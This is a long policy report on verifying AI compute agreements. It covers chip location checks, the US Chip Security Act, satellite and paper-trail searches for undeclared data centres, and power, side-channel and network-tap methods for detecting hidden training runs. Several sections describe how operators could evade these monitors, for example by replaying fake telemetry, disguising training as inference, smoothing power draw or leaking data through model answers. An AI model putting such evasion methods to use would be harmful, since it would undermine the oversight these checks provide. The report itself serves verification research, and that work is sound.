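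CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This makes sense because checking one more chip from a landmark costs almost nothing, whereas an inspector has to travel. The simulations are less informative about how many diverted chips either method would miss. CSET recommends using timing to produce leads and inspectors to investigate them.

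CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report by the think tank IAPS, gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years. All of these sums are far smaller than the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment. Following up the leads may well cost more than producing them. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology, and that the Trump administration's $450 million budget request for the agency for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

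CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. In the interview, co-author Jacob Feldgoise said the amount of smuggling that the added costs would deter is "unknowable". To address weak points in the chain of custody, the report recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

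### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether someone has diverted the chip. Timed replies or periodic on-site audits would qualify, and the department could choose just one method.

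The department would have the same year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there were signs of tampering. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for each of these steps. The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could require them up to two years after that. If the act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic checks would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

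Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two criticisms that matter for verification. "Periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them, as the smugglers in Allen's testimony did. The act would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would be the beginnings of a registry.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has also warned against backdoors and kill switches in its chips. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill expressly rules out being read as requiring kill switches or mechanisms that stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

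Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, and the reaction he describes concerns whether the feature can be built, not whether it would withstand a determined state.

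An Nvidia product supports the narrower claim. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and the delay of their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States.

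Voltgrid News points out that the announcement did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed statements, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 alone.

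The act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other bills on chip exports. The defence bill's text came out on December 8. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it the same week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites Bloomberg as saying Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. At that point, neither chamber had voted on the final text.

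### An exporter's tracking system and a shared registry

Under the Chip Security Act, the United States would track the chips that companies sell abroad under its export rules. An agreement between rivals would also need to cover chips that the act does not cover, including those inside the United States, where American developers do much of their training, and those that Huawei makes and sells within China. China could not use the act to check American compliance, and the United States would learn little from it about Chinese production.

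The two systems also face different opponents. A smuggler in Malaysia has to evade the authorities, whereas a state that breaks an agreement controls its own customs service, police and internet cables. It can refuse entry to inspectors, and it is unlikely to let a rival's embassy summon chips from its military data centres. Avellar and Grunewald say that export verification can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. Parties to an agreement need more certainty, because a registry that accounted for 99% of the world's leading AI chips would still miss about 200,000.

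It also matters who runs the system. If Nvidia creates the secret keys and keeps copies, China cannot be sure that a signed reply comes from a chip in Texas rather than from an American computer imitating one. The United States would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips. A shared registry would need a key-creation procedure that both sides could inspect and landmarks that both trusted. Each side would also have to let the other read the registry, or at least check parts of it.

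Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls would still test mechanisms that international agreements could later use. This is partly why Rehman wants the Commerce Department's optional record to be compulsory. Much of the engineering would carry over to such agreements, including the signed replies and the procedures for catching dummy servers.

Existing chips would be harder to account for. A registry that starts on the day of an agreement has to begin with each state declaring the chips it already has, and the owners of smuggled chips have a reason to leave them out. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 875,000, so a declaration could leave out several hundred thousand chips and still fit the available evidence.

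## Finding undeclared data centres

Even if a verifier confirms that every declared chip is in place and checks everything those chips calculate, a state could still break the agreement in an unreported building. Hidden capacity means chips that could be used to break a rule and that the verifier does not know about. Stricter monitoring of declared sites gives a state that intends to cheat more reason to use hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as compute limits get lower. Tracking new chips and controlling known ones are less likely to fail, because a verifier can deal with those chips one at a time.

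A working chip registry would narrow the search to chips sold before the agreement began, but that is already a large stock.

### Chips with a known owner and a known address

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. The facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total.

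Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but it is probably a measure of computing power, and the number of physical chips would be different. Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents as the computing power sold by the end of 2025. The 15% is also out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered just 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

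Epoch AI now covers 99 sites. According to its *Methodology*, these held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Capacity at unknown addresses has probably still grown from its November 2025 level of about 12.5 million H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell another 23 million in 2026.

The census is a poor guide to how well a determined search would do. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources and concentrates on large American sites, so an intelligence agency or a treaty inspectorate could find many more. But secret sites would be harder to find than most of those in the census, whose owners were not hiding them. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement or a news report, which a secret site would not offer, and then looks for the building. After reading that Amazon had data centres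 in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Koopmanschap and Barten also use the ownership figures to put a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million. This bound is weak because a million is only 5% of the total, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The figures for China in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to as many as 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

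A known owner can also hide chips. A government could order a domestic company to move 50,000 of its chips to a secret building and leave them out of the national declaration. Customs records are a partial check, because a verifier can use them to estimate each country's total independently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. A verifier could compare a declaration with an estimate like this, but the estimate is far too rough to reveal a shortfall of 10,000 chips.

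### Recognising a data centre from above

Satellites can search a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, if nobody is trying to conceal the site, satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Detection becomes much less reliable below that. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW.

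The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by the cooling units on the roof or around the walls, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans also give an estimate of a site's power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

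Smaller sites can use more ordinary cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents to use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The servers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers next to such a small building would look unusual.

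A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but this equipment looks just as ordinary in a sharper picture, and a state can close its airspace.

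The 10 MW figure is based on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show whether the program could find them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller facilities.

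The study could also overstate how easy some larger data centres are to find. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building, but a state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency could still use it by spacing its chips out.

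A 10 MW site does not always hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW once servers and network switches are included, so 10,000 would need about 15 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that gets an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW, or about 4,800 per 10 MW. Colossus 2 gets about 11,800 per 10 MW. As chips become more efficient, a site just too small to recognise will hold more compute.

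*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that even a clear picture of a data centre does not reveal whether it contains AI chips. Someone therefore has to follow up each candidate site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, but inspectors could still work through a list of that length. For data centres above 0.1 MW, the size of a 100-chip site, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000.

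### Power records and ground sensors

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when they are closed. A utility can easily see a 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have large loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Power records are therefore most useful when combined with images. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW at three in the morning would be worth inspecting.

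Getting the records is harder in a state that is cheating. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest obtaining grid data through espionage, or using devices that measure activity on the grid. They also point out that a state could put the data centre inside a power plant. If the site generates its own electricity, the utility has no customer record to hand over.

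Infrared cameras on satellites can look for the heat that data centres give off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because so much heat is difficult to mask, but they also list pumping the heat into a large body of water as a way to evade detection.

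Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even from an underground site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, since they work only near the site and vibration dampers might defeat them. Intercepting internet traffic is even less promising, because the heavy exchange of gradients stays on the cluster's internal network, which an operator can disconnect from the outside world.

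### Concealing a large site

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state is actively concealing, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The range is their judgement, and they say researchers have not studied concealment enough to narrow it.

Teague and colleagues assessed in detail whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Existing submarine cables could carry the 150 to 200 MW required, and the sea would remove the heat. Thermal cameras would be unlikely to detect the site unless the water was shallow and calm.

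Maintenance would be a much bigger problem. Technicians in a large cluster regularly have to clean or reseat optical connections, and with current underwater designs they would have to raise the whole capsule first. A state could install many spare chips and links, but would still face long delays.

Building an underwater data centre would also attract attention. Its capsules are pressure vessels, which take skills similar to those needed to build submarines, and only 14 to 17 countries build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an industrial plant on land.

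A declared data centre might be a good place to hide an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest checking AI data centres for hidden rooms that could hold one. Satellite images would help little, because inspectors already know that the building is a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Ten thousand extra H100s would add only 5–8% to the power of a 200 MW site, well within that error. Inspectors would have to compare the floor plans with the building, and the metered power with what the declared chips should use.

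### Paper trails and insiders

Building a data centre produces documents that may be easier to find than the site itself. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Permit applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI relies heavily on these permits, but many governments do not publish them, and a government would not publish one for a site it was building in secret.

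A government hiding a data centre would find foreign suppliers harder to silence than domestic ones. Data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could expose an undeclared project, according to Baker and colleagues. Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, so that governments could compare the reports with customs data. A state could try to avoid detection by buying through shell companies or making the chips at home.

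A large site also needs builders, technicians and engineers, any of whom might report it. Wasil and colleagues propose encouraging them with anonymous reporting channels, legal protection and financial rewards. Their model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. These informants, however, reported a company to their own government. Someone who tells a foreign inspectorate about a secret military data centre may be committing treason, and the risk of prison makes a reward less persuasive.

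Wasil and colleagues recognise that a state could physically or digitally prevent its employees from contacting the verifier. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews, which would let employees speak without having to seek out an inspector. If everyone at a laboratory has to attend, an interview doesn't mark anyone out as an informant. But inspectors can summon only people they know about, who may not include the staff of a hidden site. Interviews at declared laboratories could still reveal that colleagues have left without explanation, which is one reason to monitor where AI researchers work.

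Smaller sites are harder to find in satellite images. They also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so methods that rely on staff or documents work less well too. The smallest site that intelligence agencies could find by combining every method is hard to estimate from public information, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

### Time to a violation

A hidden site has to escape detection only until it finishes the forbidden training run. The time it needs is the compute of the run divided by the combined useful speed of the chips. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The times for other sites and limits are:

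| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times assume that the chips form one well-connected cluster, though low-communication training might let a state combine several smaller sites. Newer chips would shorten the times. The average chip in Nvidia's 2026 sales is four times as fast as an H100, and a state with 10,000 chips of that speed could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days at the same utilisation.

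How hard an undeclared data centre is to find depends heavily on the limit set on training compute, and proposed limits differ widely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a strict limit: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. To exceed 10²⁷, a state would need something like 100,000 hidden H100s running for most of a year, and a site of that size is the hardest to conceal. A thousand H100s, cooled by chillers like those at a hospital, could exceed 10²⁴ in a month.

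The same calculation gives the largest hidden stock of chips that a verifier can miss and still stop a training run before it finishes. Suppose it takes 60 days from the start of a run to notice the site, get inspectors there and shut it down. A state could then complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 48,000 hidden H100s, a run of 10²⁵ with 4,800 and a run of 10²⁴ with only 480. Satellites can probably find the first site if nobody has concealed it. The second is below the 10,000-chip mark, and the third is far too small to recognise from above.

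The search for an undeclared data centre can start while it is being built, before any training run begins. In Epoch AI's 2025 census, the largest sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. During that time, satellites could photograph the cleared land, the new roofs and the cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 chips would take less time to build, and a state could avoid most of the visible work by using an existing factory. If the site was already running when the agreement began, there would be no construction to observe.

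The time available to find a hidden site is also likely to shrink over the life of an agreement, because the parties would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. With each tenfold reduction, the same site could reach the limit in a tenth of the time, or a site a tenth of the size could reach it in the same time.

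## Detecting training from power use and network traffic

An operator that has declared every chip can still break an agreement by secretly switching some of them from inference to training. The switch would not show up in the registry or on satellite images, so the verifier needs evidence of what the chips are calculating. The easiest evidence to collect is the chips' own continuous readings of power draw, temperature and memory use, but these pass through software that the operator controls.

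### Readings from the operator's software

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much the built-in readings reveal. They logged nine readings once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop processor to the B200. The 1,404 runs included training, inference and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program that had learned from labelled examples then classified 30-second stretches of the readings as training or not, with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

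The two researchers also acted as a cheating operator. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways, then improved the detector with examples of those disguises. The detector caught every disguise it had learned from. When they left one type of disguise out of its examples, its accuracy on that type averaged 95.2%, and it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once. It did worst against disguises that exploited knowledge of how it worked, catching 43–87% of those it had not learned from.

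All of these rates assume that the readings are genuine. An operator could have its software return invented numbers, or replay an hour of readings from honest inference while the chips train. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that no improvement to the detector can solve this. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method needs three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, signatures that stop anyone substituting or replaying readings, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the first and third of these do not yet exist.

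The built-in readings are more useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers, because a customer who rents chips does not control the host machine's software. In an agreement between states, the operator may control everything in the building, including that software.

### Sensors that the verifier owns

The verifier could instead attach its own equipment. One option is sensors that measure side channels, which are physical traces of computation such as power draw, heat and electromagnetic emissions. A second option is a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cluster's links. Baker and colleagues think the main advantage of both is that inspectors could add them to existing data centres, whereas new security features inside the chips might mean replacing millions of chips.

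The operator may suspect that a sensor contains hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and the verifier may suspect that the operator has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on one simple, published design. The operator could scan all the devices, keep them disconnected from the internet and dismantle a random sample. The verifier could put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering and regularly inspect some of them. The verifier could analyse the data on a small separate cluster that it supplied and ran, while the operator controlled what information left the room.

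Putting a sensor on every AI chip would give more precise readings, but it would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

### Measuring a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 about ten million times a second, using a loop around the power cables that picks up the current's magnetic field. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran inference on 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, or did one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program classified each trace mainly by how much of its fluctuation was slow and how much was fast. It told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not among its examples.

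The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power draw when the chip updates the parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step, so the chip does less arithmetic. Nearly all of the useful signal is in fluctuations slower than 20,000 cycles a second. Gargiulo and Kulp still achieved about 95% accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower meter might be enough.

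They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four different ways. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had learned only from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time (a 95% confidence interval), and 98–100% of the time when they added a rule that looks for the dip in power. Disguising the training slowed it by 28–69%.

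These results come from a single chip, and every training trace contained at least one complete update. The inference traces covered the reading of prompts but not the generation of answers. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later showed how much the choice of examples matters. Kimpson applied both published versions of the earlier study's detector to new recordings from an H200. One version classified all permitted prompt reading as training. The other made few such errors but completely missed one form of hidden training. Different recording settings in the two studies may explain part of the failure, but a verifier moving between data centres would face such differences too.

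Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The verifier records the operator's declared work, and a program learns the normal range of those recordings. Anything too far outside that range counts as undeclared. Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling, with a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor scored a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked abnormal.

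On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and 47 of them began while an alarm was already on. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had been hardest to detect in the two earlier studies.

This method depends on a trustworthy baseline recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the baseline, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. Inspectors would notice that failure, but other failures give no warning. With one badly constructed baseline, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. A small amount of training in the baseline could also make the monitor miss some hidden training, again without warning.

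Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions, and test the finished monitor with known training runs. Proposals to check nuclear warheads against a reference warhead face a similar difficulty, because someone has to prove that the reference is genuine.

An alarm from this monitor also means only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. To avoid such alarms, the operator would have to declare every kind of work in advance, and the list would be far longer for a commercial data centre that serves many models than for Kimpson's test chip.

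### Measuring a whole site

A power meter on a building's supply would be much simpler than a probe on every chip, but it records only the building's total power use. Kimpson and colleagues used their simulated data centre to test whether the rhythm of training is still recognisable in that total. Training causes repeated dips in power, and the interval between them drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal.

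To follow the drift, their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second in every frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies with the fewest large jumps. This technique, called Viterbi tracking, was already used in sonar. Training produces one strong frequency that drifts slowly, whereas inference produces scattered fluctuations that no smooth path can follow for long.

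Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. The tracker detected between 96% and 100% of undisguised training, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. With moderate drift, the detection rate of the better of two fixed-frequency searches fell from 98% to 23%. A simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough, provided each reading averages the power over no more than half a second.

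The tracker also detected training under most disguises. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds at 46 settings, and it caught at least 95% of the recordings in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. Real training runs last much longer, so they combined the evidence from a whole day and caught 87% of 200 simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Nearly all the runs they missed would have escaped the same test even with longer monitoring.

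This disguise makes learning less efficient. In one trial, a small language model needed 93% more training compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 H100s would take 224 days instead of 116. Another version of the disguise raised the compute needed by 267%, and the tracker detected all of those runs within six hours.

No one has yet tested the tracker on power data from a real data centre with many chips. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and could not check it against real recordings. In the standard simulation, the main training run uses 90% of the power for AI work. The tracker still found runs that used 20%, but the rest of the load then came from smaller training jobs, unlike at a site where a quarter of the chips secretly train while the others do inference.

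The tracker detects a regular rhythm, but things other than training can produce one. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power-management system caused fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. Large batches of inference may also have a regular cycle. The verifier could list the known rhythms of each site, but an operator could then try to make its training match one of them.

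Power smoothing is a more serious problem for the claim that hiding training slows it substantially, because Meta's version barely slowed training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated something similar and still detected every training run, but their simulation may not match Meta's system. If batteries do the smoothing, the verifier can put its meter between the batteries and the chips. That does not help if the chips run dummy calculations during pauses to keep power use steady, as they did at Meta's site.

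Even a clear rhythm does not show how much computation took place, which matters if an agreement allows some training. Total energy use looks like a natural measure of this:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

Here E is the energy the meter records, C₁ the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones. Each declared operation takes energy r₁ and each hidden one r₂, and E₀ is the overhead, such as the energy an idle chip uses. If the verifier knew all the other values, it could calculate C₂.

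The energy per operation varies, however. In their study of total energy, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule on an A100 using a single number format, depending mostly on the values the chip multiplied. If the declared work took 1.10 but the verifier had to allow for 2.19, the difference could power about two hidden operations for each declared one, because the least energy-intensive hidden operations took only 0.51.

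The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With both limits, energy readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format. The 116% is an upper limit, but a schedule the team constructed did hide 41%.

Under the strictest extra conditions, which include re-running the declared work, the upper limit falls to 5.9%. If the same percentage held at a site with 100,000 H100s, it would still amount to 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days.

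### Tapping the network

Network traffic can reveal more than power use because chips send each other gradients during training. Inference needs little traffic between groups of chips, so even the amount of traffic between servers helps distinguish the two, as does its timing. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that when one chip lags during an exchange, the others alternate between sending at full speed and waiting, and that network switches can record this pattern microsecond by microsecond.

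Baker and colleagues consider taps between racks, between servers and between individual chips. Taps between individual chips would capture the most traffic, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chip, because the fastest links are proprietary and sometimes sit in the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss what the chips inside each server exchange. Neither is much use on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Baker and colleagues also list the software problem of proving from recorded traffic that a cluster did only the declared work as unsolved.

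A tap on a data centre's outside links has the more limited purpose of stopping the operator from secretly getting results out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that records all traffic in and out. For each group of data packets, the device calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any of the data changes and that nobody can convert back into the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier can pick a hash at random and require the operator to produce the matching data and repeat the work behind it in a secure facility.

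Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a secret message, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It then sends the packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to hide a message in their timing.

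Checking a few thousand hashes would be enough to detect fairly low rates of misreporting. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

The team designed the device for links that carry 100 gigabits a second. So far they have only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packets at 100 gigabits a second, so the speed looks achievable. Storage looks affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of records would take up at most 200 petabytes for the verifier and 1,260 petabytes for the operator. The operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost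 of such a data centre.

The device does not record traffic between the chips, so an operator could train a forbidden model inside the building. The device would only make it harder to get the model out. Even this protection has a large gap, because the operator could hide information in the answers that the declared models send to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect the gap to shrink as developers make inference exactly repeatable.

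The device also doesn't limit secret messages coming in, and inspectors would have to rule out every other way of sending data, including radio signals and power lines. A forbidden model could be valuable even if it never left the building, because it might do research there and send out only short results.

### False alarms across thousands of chips

Kimpson's chip monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be far higher, because the chip was idle for most of those hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but such a short test cannot rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips.

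If inspectors monitor 10,000 chips and have time to investigate only one false alarm a week, each chip can cause a false alarm only once every 10,000 weeks on average, or about every 192 years. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor was this reliable, its developers would have to run it on 10,000 chips for three weeks without a false alarm.

The verifier does not have to respond to every chip separately, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Take the 3.06% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, and assume that the readings are genuine. If all 10,000 chips were doing inference, the detector would wrongly flag about 306 of them in any 30-second window, with a standard deviation of 17. Now suppose the operator switches 2,500 chips to disguised training and the detector catches only 43% of them, the lowest rate in the hardest tests. The expected number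 of flagged chips is then:

7,500 × 0.0306 + 2,500 × 0.43 ≈ 1,305

An alarm that went off at 400 flagged chips would catch this run within a minute and would almost never go off by chance.

The calculation assumes that errors on different chips are independent, which is unlikely. A software update or a new model could change every chip's power draw at once. In Kimpson's tests, short baselines recorded on a single day flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days. If that happened across the whole site, the count would rise to 2,900, more than twice the figure for the hidden training run. Inspectors would have to treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate, as they do with anomalies in nuclear safeguards, and the operator might have an innocent explanation.

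A single meter for the whole site would cause far fewer false alarms. If 1% of five-minute recordings raised one, there would still be about three a day, but the test that combines a whole day's recordings raised only three in 2,000 simulated runs. A verifier that applied this test once at every data centre above 10 MW worldwide might expect only two false alarms, even at the high estimate of 1,325 sites. A real site could produce more false alarms than the simulation, because equipment with its own steady rhythm could set off the alarm day after day.

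## Checking training records and building checks into chips

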